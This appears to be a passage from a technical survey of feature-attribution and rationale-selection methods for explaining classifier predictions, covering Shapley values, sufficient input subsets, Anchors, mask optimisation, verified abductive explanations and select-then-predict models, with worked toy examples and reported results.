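A saliency score rates a single unit, but the units in a selection have to work together. For another invented review, "hilarious, funny and moving", a classifier starts at a probability of 0.40 for "positive". It adds 0.40 if "hilarious", "funny" or both are present, and 0.15 if "moving" is present. The Shapley values are 0.20 for "hilarious", 0.20 for "funny" and 0.15 for "moving".

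| Selection | p(positive), selection alone | p(positive), selection hidden |
|---|---|---|
| hilarious, funny | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| hilarious, moving | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| funny, moving | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The two words with the highest Shapley values duplicate each other. Keeping only those two gives a probability of 0.80, whereas keeping either one with "moving" gives the full 0.95. The top two words are therefore not the most sufficient pair, but they are the most comprehensive, because hiding them lowers the probability more than hiding any other pair.

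Leave-one-out ranks the same words in the opposite order. It scores "hilarious" and "funny" at 0, because hiding either one has no effect, and "moving" at 0.15. Its top two words are "moving" and one of the duplicates, which is the best choice for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. Selecting only words that score above 0 leaves just "moving", and the model's predicted probability from that word alone is only 0.55.

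Another difficulty, described in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), is that in some models the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly 0. For example, suppose a model has two yes/no features and outputs 1 whenever the first is "yes". If the first is "no", the output is 0 when the second is "yes" and 4 when it is "no". Suppose both features are "yes" and the masking convention replaces a hidden feature with "yes" or "no" at equal odds. Revealing the first feature before the second lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, and revealing it afterwards raises the average from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is −0.5. Anyone who keeps the feature with the largest absolute score will select the second, even though the first alone guarantees the output.

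Krishna and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their scores, which they describe as typical. The resulting selection can mix words that supported a prediction with words that opposed it. For a mixed film review, a reader could see "dreary" highlighted as an explanation of a positive prediction. An explanation meant to show support for a prediction should include only words with positive scores, or mark supporting and opposing words differently.

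Searching directly for a subset avoids some of these problems because it evaluates the group rather than each member separately, but it usually requires running the model more times.

### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest rule is to select a fixed number of words, regardless of the input's length. Selecting a percentage of the words adjusts for length but not for content. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give the example "It's just incredibly dull." A limit of 20% allows one word, and the attention scores select "incredibly", which could just as easily appear in a rave review. At a limit of 40%, their method selects "incredibly dull".

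A threshold lets the number of selected words vary, but a threshold that works for one method or text length may not work for another. In the "superb" review, a threshold of 0.20 selects both adjectives under Shapley values and neither under leave-one-out. Length matters because Shapley values add up to a fixed total, the change in the predicted probability. If that change is 0.65 and the review has 400 words, the average score is about 0.0016, so a threshold that suited a four-word review might select nothing.

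Another option is to keep the highest-scoring run of consecutive words. Such a span is easier to read than scattered words, and the model may handle it better. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared both types on four datasets, using BERT and two related models. They adjusted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better for both. On medical abstracts, spans covering 10% of the text scored 0.85 on sufficiency, compared with 0.43 for scattered words, but only 0.55 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.80. One likely reason is that an abstract repeats its main finding, so one passage can be enough for the prediction, while others still support it when that passage is hidden.

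Chrysostomou and Aletras also proposed setting the length separately for each input. Their method masks the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and records how much the model's output changes each time. It selects the set of words whose masking changes the output most. This set can be shorter than the limit because masking more words sometimes restores part of the original prediction. Average length fell from 20% of the text to about 16% on film reviews and news, and from 10% to 7% on medical abstracts. Testing lengths at intervals of 2% of the text, instead of after every word, made the procedure about seven times faster on long texts.

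One can use the same comparison to choose a scoring method and to decide between spans and scattered words. The table compares the best result from any fixed setting with the result of choosing all three for each input.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, best fixed | Comprehensiveness, flexible | Sufficiency, best fixed | Sufficiency, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
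| News topics | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The gains in comprehensiveness are to be expected, because the method keeps whichever selection changes the output most when masked, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same change. Trying more options will therefore almost always raise it. Sufficiency is a more independent check because the method doesn't use it to choose a selection. It was lower than with the best fixed setting on all four datasets, partly because the selections were shorter.

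A flexible length is still better than an arbitrary percentage for finding which words the prediction depended on. To find which words were enough, one should instead add words in order of their scores until the selection alone reproduces the prediction to within a stated margin. With Shapley values, this procedure would select all three words in the "hilarious" review, although two are enough.

### Disagreement between scoring methods

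Different methods will probably give different selections for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a news classifier, they took the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average text. Plain gradients and gradient times input, which are closely related, had 61% of their words in common, compared with about 25% for two random selections of this size.

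They also report that most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the words at the same rank. Order doesn't matter once the ranking has become a selection, so the overlap is more informative. But overlap can mislead when there are few features. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven fields for each criminal defendant, they compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so agreement can't fall below 60%. The full rankings showed the disagreement more clearly. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation between rankings was negative for a number of defendants.

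Agreement between methods varied even more on images. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Scoring larger units may have increased agreement, but the methods also differed between the two pairs, so the comparison can't establish that.

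The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also account for the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. If a defendant has no prior offences, gradient times input gives that field a score of 0, however much the clean record lowered the predicted risk. Integrated gradients also gives it 0 if the baseline is zero offences, but would give the clean record some weight if the baseline were the average number. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the disagreement on COMPAS and identifies the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation.

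More generally, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) points out that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs, and that two popular families of methods implicitly target different ones. In the "superb" review, a Shapley explanation divides the credit between both adjectives, but "superb" alone is also a correct explanation because it was enough for the prediction. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't prove that one of them is wrong.

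Practitioners have had little guidance on choosing between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In a separate survey, participants who chose between two conflicting explanations picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, its publication date and whether the result matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favors plausibility over faithfulness. A better approach is to mask each candidate selection and compare the effects on the prediction. Planting a known important feature in the data can also show which methods find it.

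Retraining the model can also change the scores. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for electrocardiograms, models trained on the same data from different random starting points performed well, but their saliency maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this variation is unavoidable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and always put one feature above the other. Averaging scores over many models gives a stable result, but it describes the group, and someone whose loan application was rejected by one model needs the scores for that model.

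### The impossibility result

A stronger objection applies even to a single model with exact scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that if a scoring method is complete and linear, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

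To see why, suppose a credit model uses only income. Its output is 0.2 at a baseline income of 30,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of 50,000. Completeness requires the score of income to be 0.4, whether the output rises steadily from 30,000 to beyond 50,000 or peaks at 45,000 and is falling by 50,000. Earning slightly more would help the applicant in the first case but not in the second, and no rule that uses only the score can distinguish the two. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up a separate curve for each feature, because each score then depends only on that feature's curve.

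The proof assumes that features vary continuously and that the model could come from a moderately rich class, one whose outputs can bend several times between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The proof shows that scores alone, without further knowledge of the model, can't guarantee an answer to questions about small changes to an input, whether a model relies on a spurious feature, or what a person could change to get a different decision. It doesn't show that scores are usually misleading in practice.

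The most direct response is to state the question and run the model. For the credit applicant, this means raising the income slightly and seeing how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, and report that repeated evaluations of the model can outperform more complicated scoring methods once the task is clear. The plain gradient, though not complete, also gives the right answer here if the change is small enough. Neither method shows how the applicant compares with someone earning 30,000, which integrated gradients was designed to do.

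Another response is to restrict the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the models that would give both the observed prediction and the observed explanation form a less complex class than the models that would give the prediction. They measure a class's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if the model's output can't change or bend too sharply. A developer can also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the input.

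Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless". Their definition doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an explanation can rule out many models and still count as uninformative if the remaining models are just as complex. The criticism is strongest for a person who receives only a prediction and a list of scores, since an auditor who can run the model has other ways to check the explanation.

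Scores can also be used to answer some narrower questions with a guarantee, such as whether a feature can be safely discarded. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed that very low SHAP scores across a dataset aren't enough. They built a model whose output depends on a feature that scores 0 on every real data point. This is possible because marginal sampling evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of values, where its output can be chosen to cancel the feature's effect on the scores. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the unrealistic combinations are scored too. If a feature's exact scores are 0 on all the combinations this can produce, including the real data, the model doesn't depend on the feature for any of them. This justifies dropping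 a feature from the whole model, but it doesn't help to explain a single prediction.

A more radical option is to drop the assumptions behind the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness too restrictive and keeps only linearity, building scores for complicated models from scores for very simple ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features. It proves that one score per feature can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. Scoring groups is the more promising direction for selection, because a selection is already a claim about a group of features.

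Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't apply directly to words that are either visible or hidden. The underlying problem remains, though, because "superb" can have the same Shapley value in two classifiers whose outputs change differently when the word is hidden, as in the first section. One run of the model without "superb" is enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

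## Searching for the smallest set of inputs that keeps the prediction

Besides checking a selection, a method can find one by running the model on different groups of words, with the rest masked, until a small group keeps the prediction. Most inputs have far too many groups to try them all, so practical methods try only a small share.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a simple search that works with any model. It needs an output to explain and a threshold that this output reaches on the full input. It then repeats three steps:

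1. Hide each visible unit in turn and find the one whose absence leaves the output highest. Keep that unit hidden, and continue until no unit is visible.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, reveal the units in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the output reaches the threshold. The visible units form a sufficient input subset.
3. Set this subset aside by keeping it hidden. If the remaining units still reach the threshold, go back to step 1 with those units. Otherwise stop.

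The table traces the search on the invented review "superb acting, brilliant script" with a threshold of 0.80.

| Action | Words now visible | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all four | 0.95 |
| Hide "acting", then "script" | superb, brilliant | 0.95 |
| Hide "brilliant" | superb | 0.90 |
| Hide "superb" | none | 0.30 |
| Reveal "superb" and return {superb} | superb | 0.90 |
| Set "superb" aside | acting, brilliant, script | 0.85 |
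| Hide "acting", then "script" | brilliant | 0.85 |
| Hide "brilliant" | none | 0.30 |
| Reveal "brilliant" and return {brilliant} | brilliant | 0.85 |
| Set "brilliant" aside and stop | acting, script | 0.30 |

The first subset takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs of the model. For p units the number is p(p + 1)/2, so the number of runs per subset grows with the square of the input's length. A 145-word review needs 10,585 runs, compared with 146 for leave-one-out. The runs within a round don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do them in batches.

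Step 1 continues to the end even if the output drops below the threshold, because the output sometimes recovers as more units are removed. Stopping at the first drop could leave an unnecessarily large subset. Working backwards from the full input also helps with words that act together. If the search started from an empty input and added one word at a time, the "not" in "not bad" would add little to the output until "bad" was also present.

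Carter and colleagues prove that hiding any one unit of a returned subset lowers the output below the threshold, and that hiding all the returned subsets together in the original input does too. In the example, "superb" and "brilliant" are each sufficient, and together they are comprehensive.

The returned subset isn't always the smallest possible. Suppose a classifier gives the review "never boring, funny" a 0.90 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.60 without "funny", 0.50 without "never" and 0.20 without "boring", which leaves "never funny". With a threshold of 0.80, the search tries hiding "funny" first because that lowers the probability least, but 0.60 is too low, so it returns all three words. This subset is minimal in the sense that removing any one word takes the probability below the threshold, yet "funny" alone might give 0.85.

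The threshold also affects the explanation. At 0.88, the search on the "superb" review returns only {superb}, because "brilliant" alone reaches 0.85. At 0.92, it returns a single subset with both adjectives. A reader who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether an omitted word had no effect or fell slightly short.

Some predictions get no explanation. With every word hidden, the invented classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.70. If the threshold for a negative prediction is 0.60, the fully masked input already passes it, so the search returns no words. Carter and colleagues argue that such a default decision is hard to attribute to any particular part of the input. That is reasonable, but the person affected should then be told that the decision was the default, not given a blank explanation.

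All these results depend on how inputs are masked. Carter and colleagues replaced each masked input with its average value in the data. Random values drawn from the data changed predictions by about the same amount, whereas zeros changed them more.

Their experiments used small networks of the time. They compared their subsets with selections of the same length based on LIME, integrated gradients and leave-one-out, using beer reviews that a recurrent network had rated highly for aroma. These selections often fell far short of the threshold and had to be considerably longer to reach it. This comparison favours the search, because the search is designed to find small subsets that reach the threshold. A more independent test used 422 networks that predicted whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the other methods' selections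 did.

The subsets can also show differences between models with similar accuracy. Subsets sufficient for the recurrent network were typically insufficient for a convolutional network trained on the same reviews, and vice versa. Many of the convolutional network's subsets were general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", so it was probably worse at telling praise of the aroma from praise of the taste.

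### Several explanations of one prediction

The two subsets for the "superb" review are separate explanations of the same prediction. Anyone presenting them should show them separately and state that either alone is enough to keep the prediction. Merging them into one highlight would hide this, and showing only {superb} would suggest that "brilliant" had no effect.

The search can also miss valid explanations because its subsets never share a unit. In Camburu's example, an invented model rates the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Both {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are enough for its rating, but once the search finds one of them, it removes its words, including "Tastes", and can't find the other. Allowing overlaps could produce far too many explanations. If a review contains ten interchangeable compliments and any five are enough, there are 252 minimal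 sufficient subsets, and the search returns two of them.

Camburu also shows how such subsets differ from Shapley values. Her invented sentiment model scores any text containing "very good" at 0.9. If that phrase is absent, it scores text containing "nice" at 0.7. If both are absent, it scores text containing "good" at 0.6 and all other text at 0. The model therefore scores "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." at 0.9.

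| Explanation | very | good | nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient subset | selected | selected | not selected |
| Shapley value | 0.116 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

The subset contains exactly the words that triggered the rule. "Nice" has a high Shapley value because the model would use it if "good" were hidden, although the model did not use it to produce the score of 0.9. The subset is better for finding which words were enough for this prediction, and Shapley values for finding which words have influence when others are missing.

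Neither minimal sufficient subsets nor Shapley values give a complete explanation. In another of her examples, a model adds up the sentiment towards a beer's appearance, smell and taste. A review mentions an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste", and the sentiments towards smell and taste cancel out exactly. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use smell or taste. The Shapley values include all three aspects but don't show the cancellation, and they make "taste" look much less important than "smell" (0.03 against 0.15).

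Masking can create explanations that don't reflect how the model processed the original input. Suppose a model attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect of the beer, and rates the taste from "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." If "smell" and the first "amazing" are hidden, the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" and produces the same rating. The subset {"Tastes", second "amazing"} therefore passes every test of sufficiency, even though the second "amazing" did not contribute to the taste rating in the full review. The Shapley values are more faithful, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

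### Anchors

The search above tests each group with a single stand-in for the hidden words. Anchors, which Ribeiro and others introduced in 2018, instead looks for a group that keeps the prediction under most random changes to the rest of the input. If x is the original input, S the selection and z an input drawn at random, the condition is

P( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ≥ 1 − δ,

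where f is the predicted class and δ is the share of failures that the user will accept.

For the "superb" review, a program could keep "superb" and replace the other three words at random 1,000 times. If the model still predicts "positive" 960 times, the rule "a review with 'superb' in this position is positive" has an estimated precision of 96%. The 40 failures might include "superb waste, dreadful script". A reader can learn more about other reviews from this rule than from a test with blanks, but the percentage depends on how the program draws the replacements. The test is easier to pass if the program draws only words similar to the originals, an option in the Anchors software, than if it draws from the whole vocabulary.

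Anchors can be slow, and its explanations don't always pass a separate check. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks that predict the next step in a process such as a loan application, allowing ten minutes per explanation. On two datasets with long event histories, Anchors found an explanation for only 26% and 4% of predictions. Across all four datasets, the share of predictions with an explanation that passed a test of sufficiency ranged from 2% to 16%.

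However, the test drew the hidden values uniformly, so a selection found with realistic values could easily fail it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) reports better results for Anchors on film reviews. Anchors selected about 1% of the words on average, and 89% of its selections kept the prediction when random words replaced the rest. A fifth of the searches still ran out of time.

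### Learning a mask by gradient descent

If the program can compute the model's gradients, it doesn't have to try one group after another. It can give every unit a dial between hidden and visible and adjust all the dials at once. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* does this with a method called MaRC. Each unit i gets a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model receives the mixture

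x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b,

where b is an uninformative input, such as padding tokens for text or a plain colour for an image. A second mixture, x̃ᶜ, swaps the roles of λ and 1 − λ, so it shows what the first one hides. Gradient descent then minimises

−log p(c given x̃) + log p(c given x̃ᶜ) + a size penalty + a smoothness penalty,

where c is the class to explain. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness.

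On the "superb" review, the first two terms add up to about −0.06 if the mask keeps only "superb", and −1.15 if it keeps both adjectives. So MaRC would select both words together, whereas the search of Carter and colleagues returns them separately. MaRC's reader would see all the evidence for the prediction, but couldn't tell that either word alone was enough.

The smoothness penalty makes MaRC more likely to select continuous passages. Each word has a weight that also raises or lowers the mask values of its neighbours, and the penalty is smaller when this influence reaches further. "Acting" stands between the two adjectives, so MaRC might well select it too, although hiding it has no effect on the prediction. The paper defends such choices on the grounds that readers need context, because "good" means something different after "not". However, readers can't tell which of the selected words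 affected the prediction and which are there for readability.

The paper tested MaRC on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Its selections agreed better with human highlights than those of any rival, with a word-level F1 score of 0.473 compared with 0.436 for the next best. F1 combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the method found. Only a sampling approximation to Shapley values beat MaRC on both measures of faithfulness:

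| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the comprehensiveness term | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| MaRC without the smoothness penalty | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Shapley sampling | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Hiding spans of words | 0.022 | 0.415 |

Removing the smoothness penalty barely affected faithfulness, but it cut agreement with human-marked passages from 0.163 to 0.091. The penalty therefore mostly improves plausibility. Shapley sampling is the better choice for someone who cares only about which words drove the prediction.

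On 500 photographs, MaRC had the best sufficiency for both image classifiers tested, though by only 0.001 on one of them. Several methods beat it on comprehensiveness. MaRC's selections also depended on which output it explained. For a picture of an animal, it selected only the head and tail, which distinguished that animal from similar ones, when it explained the probability of the correct class, but it selected every part that counted as evidence for the class when it mostly explained the logit.

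Learning a mask is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of inputs that keeps the prediction, because gradient descent can reach a poor solution. The mask values are also fractions, so selecting inputs requires a cut-off. For BERT, each explanation took two to three minutes.

### Proving that a selection is enough

Every method so far tests a limited number of masked inputs, so an untested one could still change the prediction. An abductive explanation removes this uncertainty. It is a selection S that fixes the prediction whatever values the other units take:

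for every allowed input x′ that matches x on S, f(x′) = f(x).

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this a sufficient reason and give the example of a journal that uses a model to screen submissions. The model might reject a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, in which case changing anything else about the paper, such as its introduction, would not change the decision.

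An abductive explanation must meet a much stronger condition than sufficiency under one masking value. "Superb" is enough for a positive prediction when the other words are blank, but it isn't an abductive explanation if the model would classify "superb waste, dreadful script" as negative. If words such as "rubbish" can outweigh praise, even the two adjectives together may not be enough, and the only abductive explanation may be the entire review.

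Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by what happens to the inputs outside the selection. The last column of the table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient selection for a neural network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged.

| Kind of sufficiency | The prediction must hold when the hidden units take | Finding the smallest selection |
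|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed set of stand-in values | NP-complete |
| Probabilistic | random values, with probability at least 1 − δ | NP^PP-hard |
| Robust (abductive) | every value in an allowed range | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Whether a selection is sufficient can depend on how the hidden inputs are changed. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that 98% of the selections from Anchors remained sufficient when an attack program made small changes to the hidden pixels, but only 16% did when the hidden pixels were all set to zero. For the subsets found by Carter and colleagues' search, the figures were 98% and 46%. That search guarantees sufficiency for its own replacement values, so the failures presumably occurred because the test used different ones. A report that a selection is "sufficient" therefore means little unless it includes the values that replaced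 the hidden inputs.

### Why proofs are hard

Barceló and colleagues worked out how difficult it is to find and check abductive explanations for models with yes/no inputs. Their results cover decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off.

| Task | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
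| Check whether a selection is sufficient | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find out whether one with at most k units exists | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, and to remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

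The smallest set is easy to find for a linear model because its inputs don't interact. For each input, one can calculate how far its worst value would push the total toward a different prediction, then fix the most damaging inputs first until the rest can't change the prediction. This method doesn't work for a neural network, whose inputs do interact. If 20 pixels of a 784-pixel black-and-white image are fixed, there are 2⁷⁶⁴ ways to fill in the rest. Proving that the selection is sufficient requires showing that none of these changes the prediction, although a single counterexample is enough to show that it is insufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient selection also requires searching over possible selections.

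Finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which a person can read, according to the review of these results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency in neural networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a selection within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of units and ε is any number above 0. Selecting all n units is already within a factor of n, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. These are worst-case results, and a search may still do well on ordinary inputs.

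A minimal abductive explanation is easier to find than the smallest one. The program starts with every unit fixed and frees them one at a time, checking after each step that no combination of values for the freed units can change the prediction. If some combination can, the program fixes the last unit again. A single pass is enough, because a unit that was unsafe to free is also unsafe once more units are free. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {x₂, x₃} is minimal, since neither feature is sufficient alone, but {x₁} is also sufficient. The order in which the program frees the units determines which of these sets it finds.

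With a probabilistic explanation, fixing another unit can make the prediction less certain. In "never boring, funny", fixing "funny" and drawing the other words at random may usually give a positive prediction. Fixing "never" as well would make "never funny" more common and lower the percentage of positive predictions. Fixing all three words makes the prediction certain. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, this lack of monotonicity makes even minimal probabilistic explanations hard to compute.

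*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) also finds its exact explanations intractable, and uses a greedy search instead.

### How far proofs scale

Programs called verifiers can prove that no change to the inputs within a given range alters a network's prediction. For an image, the range is usually set by a maximum change ε to each pixel's brightness. Limiting the range makes proofs feasible for some networks, but the explanation then guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under small changes to the other inputs, not under every value they could take.

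The size of the explanation depends on ε. If ε is so small that no allowed change affects the prediction, the explanation is empty, because no pixel has to be fixed. A larger ε can require fixing most of the image. So a verified explanation may be small because ε was small, rather than because the prediction depended on few pixels. The approach also suits pixels better than words, because replacing one word with another, such as "superb" with "dreadful", is not a slight change.

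De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that standard methods struggle beyond networks with tens of non-linear units or inputs with few features. Each step requires a run of the verifier, which can take exponential time, so users set a time limit. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, standard methods keep that feature in the explanation, because freeing it might change the prediction. The explanation then mixes features that can change the prediction with features whose effect is unknown.

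De Palma and colleagues separate inputs that have a counterexample from inputs on which the verifier runs out of time. In their example, a small network classifies a breast tumour from nine measurements. The verifier proves that the first five can vary safely, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and runs out of time on the seventh and ninth. The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}. Their method labels the seventh as unknown and lets it vary in later steps, which leads to counterexamples for the eighth and ninth. Measurements 6, 8 and 9 can therefore change the prediction, possibly in combination with others, while 7 is unresolved.

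For an image of a digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the standard explanation covers much of the image and is too coarse to be useful. The pixels with counterexamples cover only a small part of the image and show how the digit could be turned into another. De Palma and colleagues report finding counterexamples in networks with hundreds of thousands of units. This is a big advance, but much of the result at this scale is evidence about which pixels can change the prediction, not proof that a small selection is enough to keep it.

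FAME speeds up the proof itself by using approximate bounds. Freeing features in batches is risky because two features can each be safe to free but unsafe together, like "superb" and "brilliant" at a threshold of 0.80. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on how much each feature j could help each rival class i, written cᵢⱼ. A whole set A of features is safe to free if

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

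where the sum runs over the features in A and bᵢ is an upper bound on how far class i leads the predicted class on the original input. This number is negative when the predicted class is safely ahead. Choosing the largest set A is then a knapsack problem, in which each feature uses up part of a limited safety margin.

This removes most of the dependence on order. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to establish. The bounds are conservative, so the selection is always sufficient within the range but may be larger than necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter run times than the leading earlier method. They also report the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common image classifier, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

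*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead starts by explaining a simplified version of the network, built so that any set of inputs that is enough to keep its prediction is also enough to keep the original network's. The method then restores detail step by step, shrinking the explanation until it is minimal for the original network. These are real improvements, but the networks are still far smaller than current language models.

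### Training a network to output its own subset

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the network to produce a sufficient selection along with its prediction. For each training input, the network outputs a class and a number between 0 and 1 for every unit, and the units that score at least 0.5 form the selection. The program then masks the other units and runs the network again. Training minimises

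prediction error + λ × (error in reproducing the prediction from the selection) + ξ × (sum of the unit scores),

where λ and ξ set the importance of sufficiency and brevity. The masking can use a fixed stand-in, random values, or an attack program that looks for the most damaging small changes. Unlike a select-then-predict model, the network makes its prediction from the whole input.

The network's main benefit is speed. On ImageNet photographs, it produced a selection in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Carter and colleagues' search took more than four minutes. The network's selections averaged 0.46% of the pixels, and 81% of them withstood the attack. The search's selections were smaller, at 0.15%, and 77% withstood it, though pixel subsets this small may make no sense to people. Withstanding this one attack doesn't prove that a selection would withstand others.

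The results for text, with BERT classifiers and hidden words replaced by a mask token, are less favourable than the paper's summary suggests:

| Dataset and method | Share of words selected | Selections that keep the prediction | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, trained network | 29% | 98% | about 0.001 s |
| Film reviews, search | 23% | 98% | 15 s |
| Sentence pairs, trained network | 39% | 96% | about 0.001 s |
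| Sentence pairs, search | 13% | 49% | 23 s |

On film reviews, the older search was just as reliable as the trained network and selected fewer words. The network was clearly more reliable only on the sentence pairs, where it selected three times as many words. How many inputs it selects also depends on the training settings. In an experiment on digits with ξ close to zero, the network selected about half of the pixels, which Bassan and colleagues attribute to the cut-off of 0.5 and the random starting values.

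Training for explanations changes the model, and accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by less than 1 point on both text datasets. The method can't explain a model already in use, because it requires replacing that model with a new network, whose explanations wouldn't describe the old one's decisions. For a new model, the selection still comes without a guarantee, but checking it against a fixed stand-in takes only one more run.

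## Training a model to predict only from what it selects

Bassan and colleagues' network still predicts from the whole input, so the units it selects may not be enough to support its prediction. A select-then-predict model avoids this by using two networks. A selector reads the whole input and chooses some of its units, and a predictor then predicts from those units alone.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) calls such models faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected text. If it receives "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and outputs five stars, the predictor did not use the caramel aroma. The design also avoids a weakness of masking tests, which is that an ordinary classifier may respond strangely to a review with most of its words missing. This predictor was trained only on such reviews.

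Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, point out that the guarantee covers sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, so the omitted words might have led to the same prediction. The guarantee also applies only to the predictor. The selector processes the whole review, so its choice of a phrase may depend on words it leaves out, or even encode an answer it has already computed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a selection can be faithful in this sense and still mislead readers.

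### The training objective

Lei and colleagues trained both networks together. For each beer review, they minimised

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where y is the reviewer's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ŷ is the predictor's rating, and zₜ is 1 if the selector chose word t and 0 if not. The first term rewards selections that are enough for an accurate rating. The second charges for every selected word, since otherwise the selector could pass on the entire review. The third charges for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

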